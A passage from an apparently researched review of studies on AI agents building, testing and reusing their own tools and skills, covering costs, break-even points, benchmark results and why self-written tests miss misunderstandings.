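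The opposite mistake is to build tools too eagerly. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a stream of 60 maths problems of eight types and let them write at most three reusable scripts. The models could almost never solve the problems without a script. Three of the types made up about 85% of the stream, but the models did not know which three, so a sensible policy was to wait until a type had come up twice before writing a script for it.

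When the researchers presented the same sequence as a game of drawing coloured balls and choosing which colours to keep, all four commercial models mostly waited for a colour to reappear before choosing it. Between 4% and 28% of their choices were colours they were seeing for the first time. When they had to write real scripts, they wrote between 88% and 100% of them for a type on its first appearance. Three of the four switched to choosing mostly on first appearance as soon as they had to attach code to their choice, even though the code's correctness did not affect their score.

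How much this eagerness hurts depends on the stream. Wang and Xu made sure that a rare type appeared near the start of each stream, and on these the patient policy scored 43.0 points against 34.6 for the eager one. On streams drawn at random from what the prompt disclosed, the difference almost disappears (37.0 against 36.7). The two GPT models also ran with their reasoning switched off. Even so, the change in behaviour between the two versions is hard to dismiss, since the sequences were identical. The models seem able to weigh future uses when that is their only task, but fail to do so when they also have a problem to solve. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide what to build and another build it, which sounds sensible, though they have not tested it.

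### Writing and testing

Paying once for a good tool and then using it cheaply is a fairly old idea for this field. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then among the strongest models, write a Python function from three solved examples of a task. GPT-4 then wrote tests from three more examples and packaged the function with demonstrations of how to call it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, used the function on 240 further problems.

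On a task about finding a meeting time that suits everyone, a tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 19% to 100%, while GPT-4 without the tool scored 56%. On a logic puzzle about the order of five objects, a tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 66% to 80%, but GPT-4 alone scored 89%. On the logic puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool costs about one fifteenth as much per answer as GPT-4 but fails nine percentage points more often. GPT-4 is therefore the better choice if a mistake costs more than the price of about ten GPT-4 answers.

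Cai and colleagues also report measured values of *q*. GPT-4 produced a tool that passed its tests in five out of five attempts on three of the six tasks, in four on another, and in three on both the logic puzzle and the meeting planner. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded every time on the three easy tasks and never on the others, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. More attempts would probably not have helped it much. In 60 trials, the models managed to correct their mistakes using error messages only twice.

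These were tidy puzzles, and the researchers had already sorted them by type. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, describe a system that Amazon uses in a warehouse. When an alarm goes off on the loading dock, an agent works through a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether an error rate has crossed a threshold, and picks a response, which can be as drastic as shutting down a robot. Originally, a second agent wrote fresh code to query the warehouse's data at each decision point, which typically took 10 to 20 turns of the loop. The new system makes one tool per decision point in advance:

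1. An agent works through three sample cases on the live data and records its code, the data it received and whether its verdict was right.
2. A model reads this record along with the written procedure and writes a candidate tool.
3. The system runs the candidate on the labelled past cases for that decision point, about 180 on average.
4. If the candidate gets some wrong, a model writes a short diagnosis and the tool-maker tries again, up to three times. The system keeps the best version.

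One full run of this process produces a tool that passes every case in a separate test set 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% when the model has only the written procedure. The record of real data helps because the procedure leaves out things that a person would look up, such as what a field is called or how to treat a missing value. But Qwen3 235B did about as well without the record (79.9%) as with it (81.1%), because it sometimes drew wrong conclusions from the record about how the data was laid out.

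The tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. Letting the main agent call them directly, without the second agent, cut it by a further 62% in a separate comparison on past alarms. The share of alarms handled wrongly also fell, from 2.8% to 1.8% with one backbone model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Some errors arose because freshly written code used a similar but wrong measurement, or because the second agent reached the right conclusion and then misreported it. In the formula, *f* was lower than *f*₀, so the tools would have been worth something even if they had saved no time.

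In the library that Amazon deployed, 42 of the 44 tools passed every test case. Most of the remaining errors came from gaps in the instructions. One procedure, for example, required a five-minute average. The first version of the tool computed one, with a small mistake at the edge of the window, and failed six cases. The rewrite failed fewer cases, so the repair loop selected it, even though it averaged over ten minutes instead of five. When the researchers clarified that instruction and added labelled cases for the other gaps, the success rate rose to 99.9% with a stronger tool-maker.

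Labelling is the part of making a tool that is easiest to overlook. Experts explained the logic of each decision point, and the researchers wrote a program that applied it to historical records. That program could not run on the live data, but people had still worked out how to make every decision before the tool-maker began. Kujanpää and colleagues show that far fewer labels would do. Five labelled cases per decision point gave a success rate of 91.8%, and a version with no labels, in which several models checked each other's work, gave 91.6%. But without labels nobody can tell which tools make up the other 8%, and the break-even formula is then no longer reliable.

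### Measured break-even numbers

Making all 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens. The tools saved roughly 8,800 output tokens per alarm, so the savings matched that number after about 90 alarms, and the agent has since used the tools on more than 5,000. This estimate is rough because it counts all tokens equally, although the model that made the tools was more expensive than the one that uses them, and because it leaves out the cost of the experts and engineers.

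*AgentProofBench* (2026) measures the break-even number for small programs that check the work of web agents, replacing a model that judges each case. With the cheaper of two models, the median program cost under two cents to make and broke even after 12 uses. With the more expensive model, it cost nearly eight cents and broke even after 10. Break-even numbers ranged from 2 to 29 uses with the cheaper model and from 2 to 36 with the other. These numbers account only for fees, so they would be too low for any program that makes more mistakes than the model it replaces.

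At the other end of the price range, *ReproBridge* (2026) describes packages that help agents reproduce the experiments in machine-learning papers. Building 36 of them cost $5,026, or about $140 each, because an agent had to read each paper and its code, repair the software and run it repeatedly. In one scenario, the packages saved $409 each time an agent used all 36, so they paid for themselves on the thirteenth round.

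The two-cent program and the $140 package both need about a dozen uses to justify their cost, but this similarity is probably a coincidence rather than a general rule. Both calculations also assume that the uses will come. A laboratory might run a file reader thirteen times in a year, but very few people reproduce the same paper that often.

### Whether agents reuse what they store

For a while, researchers had good reason to doubt that agents reused their tools at all. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems meant to get better at mathematics by building a library. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, which are small proved results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. It accumulated more than 20,000 of them, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which stores Python functions, kept 15 and reused two of them, with three successful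 reuses in 3,201 questions.

Both systems had nonetheless reported higher accuracy, so the researchers tested them with reuse switched off. LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem in a test of twelve. TroVE did better without its library in three of four areas of mathematics. The reported gains apparently came from making more attempts and correcting mistakes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have been too varied for reuse to help, and that standard software may already have covered what they had in common.

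*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up study of LEGO-Prover with newer models, found no lemma that appeared word for word in more than one finished proof. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method without a library, and about 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. On a tenth of the test problems, o3-mini solved 19% without the library. With the library, it solved 28% when given the same number of attempts, but 15% when given the same amount of computation.

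Agents now reuse what they store. The agent in *LAGO* (2026) keeps a library of procedures for parts of tasks, and 79% to 86% of the procedures it ran came from that library. This figure measures how often the agent fetched a procedure, and the paper warns that it does not show whether the fetched procedures were useful.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 in banking, consulting and law. In one condition the agent had only a command line. In another it also had a folder that persisted from task to task, and a prompt that encouraged it to save reusable tools there. In total, the agents made 75 tools and reused 42 of them in later tasks. One script for extracting text from documents appeared in 254 of the 960 runs on the banking, consulting and law tasks.

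But this reuse brought no measurable benefit. With the folder, average scores were 1.6 percentage points lower in the software company and 0.2 points lower on the professional tasks, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Cost per task rose in three of the four combinations of model and task set, for example from $0.40 to $0.44 for GPT-5.5 on professional tasks. In the fourth, it fell from $0.37 to $0.35.

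The formula suggests why. A model that is better at programming can make tools with less effort, but it also needs them less. It can write a fresh command for most of these jobs in a few lines, so *d* is already low. Using a saved tool also takes effort, because the agent has to find it and give it the right inputs. GPT-5.5's calls to its saved tools failed somewhat more often than its fresh commands, partly because it got the inputs wrong. When *d* and *u* are nearly equal, each use of a tool saves almost nothing to offset the effort of building it.

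Amazon's agent faced the same 44 questions thousands of times, each had taken many turns to answer, and labelled cases were available to test the answers. An office assistant rarely has all three advantages. Its tool library also takes more work to search as it grows, and *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that without upkeep the library can fill with redundant or outdated entries.

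### Repair

A tool can go out of date even if nobody changes it. Kujanpää and colleagues found three mismatches between their tools and the warehouse's data. In one, a field had a different type in the live data than in the data for offline testing. Freshly written code had been silently adapting to the difference, but the tool raised the same error every time, which made the cause easy to find. In another, a data source counted all events so far, although the procedure referred only to those still active.

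The third is the most worrying for anyone who relies on saved tools. A data source switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool that compares this number with a threshold of, say, 70 will keep running but give the wrong result. Amazon's system goes back to writing fresh code when a tool raises an error, but this change would not raise one. A separate monitoring agent detected the shift in values by reviewing the tools' logs.

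To fix a tool, the team reruns the process that made it, tests the new version on the held-out cases and has a person review it. Kujanpää and colleagues expect most of the advantage over hand-written tools to come from these repairs, because engineers' time is expensive and every change in the data would take more of it. That seems plausible for a company that already has the labelled cases and the monitoring. The laboratory has neither, so if its file reader starts returning the wrong column, the first sign may be a strange result in an experiment.

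## How well agent-made tools work compared with tools made by people

Whether a tool is worth making depends partly on how often it fails. In two large comparisons, one of tools for using websites and one of skills, human-made versions helped agents a good deal, while model-made versions helped little on average and sometimes did harm. But neither comparison isolates the effect of who made the tool. Later work also suggests that models do much better when they can look things up and check their results against outside facts.

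### Tools for using websites

An agent normally uses a website as a person does, by clicking and typing, with one action per turn of the loop. A tool can replace a long series of these actions with a single call. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested three existing harnesses that add such tools to a web agent:

- Hybrid-Agent calls the interfaces that a site's developers built so that other programs could send it requests. It has about 437 of these tools per site.
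- SkillWeaver has an agent set itself tasks on a site and saves the action sequences that worked as Python functions, about 88 per site. Most of the sequences came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.
- WALT has an agent look for a site's main functions, such as searching and sorting, and turn them into tools, about eight per site. The maker was probably GPT-5-mini.

The researchers ran each harness with and without its tools, using five backbone models. The tasks came from WebArena and from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark in which many tasks depend on images. The table shows success rates on WebArena, first without tools and then with them.

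| Backbone model | Hybrid-Agent (human-made) | WALT (agent-made) | SkillWeaver (agent-made) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% |

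The human-made tools raised every model's score by at least 12 points on WebArena and at least 3 on VisualWebArena. The agent-made tools raised five of the ten WebArena scores and lowered the other five, in each case by less than 5 points.

Lou and colleagues noticed that the tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that made them. With WALT, the three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools all improved, GPT-5-mini barely changed, and GPT-5 got worse. GPT-4o, which made SkillWeaver's tools, had scored 22.6% on WebArena without them. Only GPT-5-nano is clearly weaker, and it was the only model to gain on both benchmarks.

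The researchers then varied which model made the tools, using one site for each harness. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, with WALT, GPT-5 scored 47.4% without tools. It scored 37.7% with tools made by GPT-4o, 39.5% with GPT-5-mini's, and 48.2% with its own. GPT-5-nano improved with all three sets, from 17.5% without tools to 24.6%, 27.2% and 29.8%. Because making tools is expensive, the researchers tested only two sites, and they picked ones where tools had already shown the clearest effect. The pattern may therefore be weaker elsewhere.

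One explanation is that a tool preserves the way its maker would do a job. A weak model gets a procedure it could not have worked out itself, but a strong model may get one worse than what it would have improvised. The human-made tools raised GPT-5 by 13.4 points and GPT-5-nano by 12.4, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that weak models just have more room to improve.

GPT-5 gained little from the tools it made for itself. They raised its score by about one point on each of the two sites, which amounts to one or two more tasks. If that is typical, tools made by a strong model mainly help cheaper, weaker models, as when GPT-4 wrote functions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and do much less to extend what the strongest model can do.

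### Unused tools and added cost

Many of SkillWeaver's tools went unused across all WebArena tasks. A large share of these tools are built to do a whole job at once, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale, so they suit very few requests. They also tend to contain loops and conditions that work only if the page is in a particular state.

SkillWeaver's tools also worked poorly together. Agents succeeded on 42.1% of tasks where they used no tool, 39.2% where they used one, and 27.5% where they used two or more. The tools may not have caused this decline, since agents could be turning to several tools on the hardest tasks. But Hybrid-Agent showed no similar decline, even though it used two or more tools on half its tasks. It succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with no tool, 50.3% with one, and 41.2% with two or more. Lou and colleagues conclude that a good set of tools covers the common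 things people do on a site, is made of small tools that work together, and leaves the planning to the agent.

Adding tools increased token use in all three harnesses. The increase was largest in Hybrid-Agent, whose agent has to search through hundreds of interfaces and also took more steps per task with tools. Only WALT, which has eight tools per site, needed fewer steps. The human-made tools therefore raised both the success rate and the running cost, on top of what the sites had spent to build their interfaces.

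A further experiment suggests that some of the agent-made tools contained useful knowledge in an unhelpful form. Another model translated SkillWeaver's Python functions into skills, which describe the same steps in plain English. GPT-5 did better with the skills than with the tools or with neither. When following a skill, it could skip a step that didn't suit the page, whereas a program runs every step. GPT-5-nano did better with the tools, perhaps because it was worse at deciding which advice to follow.

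### What else differed between the tools

The human-made tools were also of a different type from the agent-made ones, so these results don't show that people make better tools than models do. The human-made tools send requests straight to the site, so the position of a button doesn't affect them. The agent-made tools mostly replay clicks and typing, although WALT replaces some of this with direct changes to the web address. A tool that replays clicks can fail when a page changes or when two buttons have the same name, whether a person or a model wrote it. A fair test would have people and models each write both types.

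The type of tool probably matters a lot. On VisualWebArena, the human-made tools raised GPT-5's score by only 3.4 points, compared with 13.4 on WebArena. A request to a site's interface may not help much when the task is to find something in a picture.

The harnesses also differed in ways unrelated to tools. With each of the five models, WALT without tools beat Hybrid-Agent with all of its tools. Hybrid-Agent gives the model a long, repetitive text version of each page and no screenshot, while WALT provides a shorter version and a screenshot. Adding screenshots to Hybrid-Agent reduced the benefit of its tools from 10.9 points to 6.0 on a site for managing an online shop, and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the copy of Reddit. Some of the benefit therefore came from making up for a poor view of the page. It would be useful to know how much the human-made interfaces would add to WALT's stronger harness.

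### Skills that people and models wrote

Comparing skills avoids the problem of comparing different types of tool, because a person and a model can both write the same kind of folder. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents professional tasks under three conditions: no skills, skills written by people, and skills the agent had to write for itself. Ordinary code checked every result. The results cover 84 of the benchmark's 86 tasks, because one task needed a graphics processor and the checking program for another ran out of time.

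The human-written skills raised the average success rate across seven combinations of model and harness by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 41%. Five combinations also had to write their own skills, which lowered their success rate by 1.3 points on average. The effect ranged from a gain of 1.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 for GPT-5.2.

The benefit of the human-written skills varied widely by domain. It was 51.9 points in healthcare, 41.9 in manufacturing and 23.2 in cybersecurity, but only 6.0 in mathematics and 4.5 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain most from instructions in fields that their training data covers thinly. That is plausible, but *SkillsBench Review*, a critique on Substack, points out that healthcare has only two tasks and manufacturing three. Models did worse on 16 of the 84 tasks when given the human-written skills.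 On one, which involved merging product categories, the success rate fell by 39.3 points.

The revised *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general pattern. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, and human-written skills raised the average from 33.9% to 50.5%. Software engineering and mathematics were again among the fields that benefited least, though their gains were larger than before, at 11.6 and 9.7 points.

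These averages probably overstate how well human-written skills usually work. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills than without, and reviewers ran agents both ways before accepting a task, so the benchmark partly selects for tasks on which the human-written skills help. The skills are also unusually good. They average 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale that the researchers devised, while publicly available skills average 6.2.

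Contributors also tended to write skills for their own tasks. *SkillsBench Review* found that every skill it examined came from the person who wrote the task. One of these skills compares hedge funds' holdings in the second and third quarters of 2025, the same two quarters its task covers. Li and colleagues forbid skills that contain answers or values from the task, and check for them. But a skill can follow this rule and still fit one task much better than similar ones, so an office that downloads somebody else's skill would probably gain less than 16 points.

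### What the self-written skills could have contained

Li and colleagues concluded that "models cannot reliably author the procedural knowledge they benefit from consuming". The main objection is that the prompt told agents to work out what knowledge the task required, write one to five skill documents, and only then begin the task. The agents could only write down what they already knew, before they had a chance to discover that a date column was in an unusual format or that a library's default setting gave the wrong answer. The people who wrote skills had a working solution to the task and could see how agents performed with their instructions.

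Details that can only be learned by doing the work are often the useful ones. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks that gained most from human-written skills and found things like scripts with suitable default settings, quirks of particular data sources, and exact requirements for the output file. Very thorough documentation brought an average gain of only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short or medium-length skills.

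The revised benchmark separates writing the skills from doing the task even further. One agent writes the skills, with instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh agent then attempts the task using them. All three combinations did worse with these skills than with none. The drop was 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A review of the runs found that the quality of the skills was only part of the reason. In some cases the skills presented errors as fact, but in others the second agent never found them, or writing them displaced work on the task itself.

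*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, calls for independent replication of the *SkillsBench* results. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) partially replicates them, repeating the original write-first procedure with Claude Opus 4.6 and a slightly different version of GPT-5.2. Human-written skills produced almost the same success rates as before, but the effect of self-written skills changed direction for both models.

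| Model and study | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Li and colleagues | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Yan and colleagues | 25.5% | 23.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2, Li and colleagues | 30.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Yan and colleagues | 25.0% | 32.2% | 44.8% |

So writing skills in advance seems to have a small and unstable effect, at least for these two models. It was found to have no effect on average, but the results vary a lot. Comparisons between papers are also rough, because the benchmark keeps changing. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the benchmark's current set of 87 tasks shares only 79 with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have changed too.

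### Skills built from outside evidence

Yan and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could write good skills if it was allowed to research the task first. Their system, OpenSkill, works as follows:

1. A research agent searches the web for documentation, code and tutorials relevant to the task. The system removes the benchmark's name from the queries so that the agent is less likely to find the answers.
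2. A second search gathers facts to test against, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the published output of a standard method.
3. The agent writes up to four skills and runs them on the task's files.
4. A separate session of the same model writes tests based on those facts. It can see the output files, but it cannot see the first session's code or reasoning.
5. If a test fails, the agent repairs the skills, up to three times. If the failure reveals missing knowledge rather than a bug, the system searches again.
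6. A fresh agent attempts the task with the finished skills, and the benchmark's hidden tests score the result.

OpenSkill's skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 25.5% to 43.6%, almost the 44.5% it reached with human-written skills. They raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 25.0% to 42.1%, compared with 44.8% with human-written skills.

The averages are similar, but the results differ widely between fields. In software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 59.9% of the time with OpenSkill's skills and 38.8% with human-written ones. In manufacturing, it never succeeded with OpenSkill's skills but succeeded 46.7% of the time with human-written ones. GPT-5.2 scored 27.9% on health tasks with OpenSkill's skills and 90.0% with human-written ones. Someone working in one field therefore can't assume that the two kinds of skill will work equally well, although some fields have so few tasks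 that these figures are rough.

OpenSkill is a strong result, but it doesn't show that agents can write reusable skills as well as people can. The system builds a new set of skills for each task, using that task's own files. By the time the final agent starts, another agent has spent an average of 39 minutes and about 750,000 tokens on the same problem, with web access that the automated methods it was compared with lacked. The comparison doesn't include an agent that spends the same time and money researching and solving the task directly, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from having a skill and how much from having already done the work.

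The skills did help four weaker models, which fits the pattern that Lou and colleagues found with web tools. But those models worked on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a skill from one task would help with the next.

OpenSkill also has a substantial cost. Building the skills for all 84 tasks and running each task five times cost roughly $1,800, or about $21 per task. Runs took longer on average with the skills (845 seconds) than without them (465 seconds). Yan and colleagues call the times comparable, but they compare the median with skills, 368 seconds, to the average without them. By the break-even formula, the skills can therefore recover their cost only by reducing failures.

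### Why checking is the hard step

OpenSkill automates a process common to most tool-making, in which the agent builds a tool, runs it, tests it and repairs it. Running a program reveals obvious mistakes without extra work, because the program crashes or prints an error. Tests catch programs that run but give the wrong answer, if whoever wrote the test knows the right answer.

Suppose the old weighing machine records two weights in each row, first the net weight of the sample and then the gross weight, which includes its container. The laboratory wants the net weight, but the agent assumes that "final weight" means the last number in the row, so it writes a program that returns the gross weight. The program runs without errors. To test it, the agent opens three files, notes what it believes are the correct weights, and compares them with the program's output. All three tests pass because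 the agent noted the gross weights. More tests of this kind would not reveal the mistake and would make people more confident in the wrong weights.

So a model's tests are better at catching slips, where the program departs from the model's plan, than misunderstandings, where the plan itself is wrong. In an invented example, 100 newly written tools include 60 that are correct, 20 that contain slips and 20 that rest on misunderstandings. The model's own tests catch 18 of the slips but only 2 of the misunderstandings, while tests that use expected answers from outside the model catch 18 slips and 14 misunderstandings.

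| | Correct tools | Tools with slips | Tools with misunderstandings | Share that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| Tools that pass the model's own tests | 60 | 2 | 18 | 25% |
| Tools that pass tests with outside answers | 60 | 2 | 6 | 12% |

If the agent repairs all 18 slips that its own tests caught, it has 78 correct tools instead of 60. But the 18 undetected misunderstandings remain, because no failed test prompts the agent to check those tools again.

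OpenSkill's results show how large this problem can be, even for a system designed to avoid it. Its skills passed the system's own tests on 58 of the 84 tasks, but failed the benchmark's hidden tests on 25 of those 58. The two sets of tests agreed on 61% of tasks, while predicting that every task would fail the hidden tests would have been right on 51%.

In most of the 25, the output was partly correct. In 12 of them, it passed 81% of the hidden tests on average, and the system had missed a few unusual cases. In another 11, it passed about half, often because it had the right format but the wrong numbers. In the last two, the system approved work that was entirely wrong.

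On a sample of 15 tasks, the system's tests covered 89% of the purposes behind the hidden tests, such as checking that a number is accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the coverage, so the figure may be somewhat high. A test can have the right purpose but the wrong expected number, which probably explains much of the difference between 89% coverage and 61% agreement.

Repeated repair can make skills worse. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skills. With OpenSkill it scored 82.7% when the system allowed up to three rounds of repair, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. Yan and colleagues suspect that the later repairs fitted the skills to the system's own tests at the expense of the actual task. The differences are small and come from one benchmark, but the explanation is reasonable.

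### What outside feedback adds

Outside feedback helps because it doesn't come from the model's own misunderstanding. A technician who knows the true weight of three samples would expose the wrong column immediately. Kujanpää and colleagues, who built the warehouse tools described earlier, cite similar findings from programming research, where how well a model repairs its own code depends on the feedback it gets.

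In OpenSkill, the web searches and the tests both helped. When the researchers removed both, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.5% on SocialMaze, compared with 81.6% with no skills. Adding back either one raised the score to just under 81%, and only the full system did better than having no skills. A skill written without web searches or tests can therefore make a model perform worse than it would with no skill.

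Feedback from other models is a weaker substitute, since models with similar training may share a misunderstanding. But it can work when the instructions are clear, as it did for Amazon's warehouse tools. The models there had detailed written procedures, which were harder to misunderstand than a request for "the final weight".

Developers can also use outside answers when they train a model. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training one model to make and use tools across 13 task categories. The method tests each new tool on up to 16 held-out questions, and a separate model scores the tool's quality. Testing on held-out questions penalises tools that only work on the examples their maker saw. But the method needs questions with known answers, which are scarce in the fields where ready-made tools are also scarce.

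Several well-known tool-making agents work in settings that provide good feedback. Voyager (2023) plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, trying them in the game and saving the ones that work. The game state shows whether the agent has obtained the item it wanted, so a misunderstanding is easy to detect. ToolMaker (2025) turns the code that accompanies scientific papers into tools, so people have already written and documented the difficult part. Live-SWE-agent (2025) starts with a command line and writes its own tools while it fixes software, where it can use error messages and often existing tests to check its work.

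Alita (2025) attempts a broader range of questions. It starts with very few ready-made tools and builds others as needed, often from public code. All four are evidence that agents can make useful tools during a task. But their developers compared them mainly with other agents, so the results don't show how their tools compare with ones a person made for the same job.

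## How a larger choice of tools affects performance

An agent that keeps every tool it makes or receives ends up with a long list to choose from. A longer list lets the agent do more in principle, but each added tool also makes the agent's job a little harder.

The harness normally puts a description of every available tool into the model's context, giving the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. If there are 200 tools and each description takes 250 tokens, the model has to process 50,000 tokens of descriptions on every turn. At the GPT-5 prices listed in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, the descriptions alone would cost $2.50 over a 40-turn task, or 25 cents if the provider's discount for repeated text applies throughout. They also leave less room in the context for the task itself.

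Agents can confuse similar tools. The laboratory might have one tool that reads files from its old weighing machine and another for files from the replacement. If the descriptions are vague, the agent may pick the wrong one and get a plausible but false weight. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that picks the right tool 98% of the time makes ten correct choices in a row 82% of the time, but at 95% this falls to 60%. Agents can often recover from a wrong choice, so the real losses should be smaller.

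An agent with a broad set of tools also can't tell from the tools what kind of task to expect, as it could with a narrow set, so it has to work that out before it can choose well among them.

### Pooling tools from several domains

General AgentBench measures the combined effect. In February 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave ten models 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. Each model attempted the tasks with only the tools from the relevant benchmark, and again with the tools from every domain in one list. All the tools in the combined list worked, so an agent on a search task could run code and get a valid but useless result.

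The table shows the scores of three models, first with separate tools and then with pooled ones.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 45.0 → 27.4 | 16.2 → 23.1 | 10.0 → 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | Everyday web browsing | 76.4 → 61.5 | 45.0 → 56.9 | 49.0 → 46.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 40.0 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 54.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
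| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 48.8 → 41.3 | 45.6 → 45.0 | 27.5 → 27.5 |
| MathHay | Calculating with facts from long documents | 64.0 → 64.0 | 32.0 → 36.0 | 61.3 → 24.0 |
| Tau2-Bench | Customer service | 60.0 → 32.0 | 49.0 → 48.0 | 50.0 → 46.0 |
| MCP-Bench | Combining many real services | 95.9 → 59.1 | 96.1 → 72.9 | 81.6 → 67.2 |

The published averages fell for all ten models. GPT-5's fell from 60.9 to 47.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.4 to 45.0. But Sonnet's first average seems to be the plain mean of the seven benchmarks, while its second, like both of GPT-5's, is the mean of four domain scores. Averaging by domain both times gives Sonnet 45.1 and 45.0, which is almost no change, because its gains on search offset a large loss on MCP-Bench.

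MathHay has no tools of its own, and the agent already has the documents it needs, so the pool of tools mostly adds distraction. With the pool, GPT-5's score didn't change, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 61.3 to 24.0. General trouble with long text probably doesn't explain the drop, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the ten models on three standard tests of long-document reading.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to separate the effect of irrelevant tools from that of a longer context. About half of the model's calls on WebVoyager and about 40% on Tau2-Bench went to tools from other domains, and the researchers attribute the drop in performance on these two benchmarks mainly to confusion about tools. On MCP-Bench only about 8% of calls went to such tools, but the score fell from 81.4 to 66.6, which they attribute to the longer context.

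Another of their experiments makes that second explanation less convincing. They cut the tool descriptions from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 by shortening them and removing tools that had never contributed to a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the customer-service and MCP-Bench tasks rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%. Perhaps 24,000 tokens is still enough to lower the score, or perhaps the number of similar tools matters more than the length of their descriptions. The experiments don't settle this, and they cover only one model. All ten models also date from 2025, so the size of the losses may differ in current models.

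### When extra tools help

When tools were pooled, four of the models, including both Claude models, did better on at least one search benchmark. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1 on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 29.2 to 43.1 on WebVoyager. The researchers read the runs and found that the agents had used tools from other domains.

One task required details about an AI model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With ordinary web search, the agent refined its queries over six turns and found the right model but little information about it. With pooled tools, it found a tool for searching Hugging Face directly, then used another to fetch the model's full record. So calling a tool from another domain isn't necessarily a mistake. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unusually suitable tool, and some models are better than others at finding it.

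### Longer runs and repeated attempts

An agent that struggles with a large choice of tools might recover if it has more time. To test this, the researchers made five of the models keep working until they had filled a set amount of context. Whenever an agent tried to stop, the harness prompted it to continue.

In some cases, a larger token budget helped at first, then stopped helping. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved from 5.1% with a budget of 64,000 tokens to 20.1% with 112,000, but scored 18.1% with 128,000. Some of the early gain may just come from having room to work, since the tool descriptions fill much of the smallest budget. On the tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% at 64,000 tokens to 30.3% at 128,000. Agents often failed tasks with a larger budget that they had solved with a smaller one, partly because each run started afresh and could take a different path.

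Forcing an agent to continue after it would have stopped is a rather harsh test, because the agent may abandon a correct answer. But the pattern was similar with two gentler methods, one in which the agent summarised its progress before each turn and another in which it received feedback from GPT-5. The feedback raised scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the tool-use tasks still fell from 50.4% to 38.7% as the budget grew.

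The alternative is to run the agent several times and keep the best answer. Qwen3-235B solved 22.5% of programming tasks in one attempt and 40.0% at least once in four attempts. But when the model compared its attempts in pairs and picked a winner, its success rate was only 29.7%. GPT-5 was generally no better at judging the attempts, and on search tasks it was much worse. Extra attempts therefore help most when something outside the model, such as a set of software tests, can identify the correct one.

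### Breadth from a few general tools

An earlier experiment suggests, however, that an agent can be broad without a large loss in performance. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of general tools that would handle many kinds of task. Its agent, OpenHands-Versa, has a command line, a Python session, a file viewer and editor, a web browser and a search engine.

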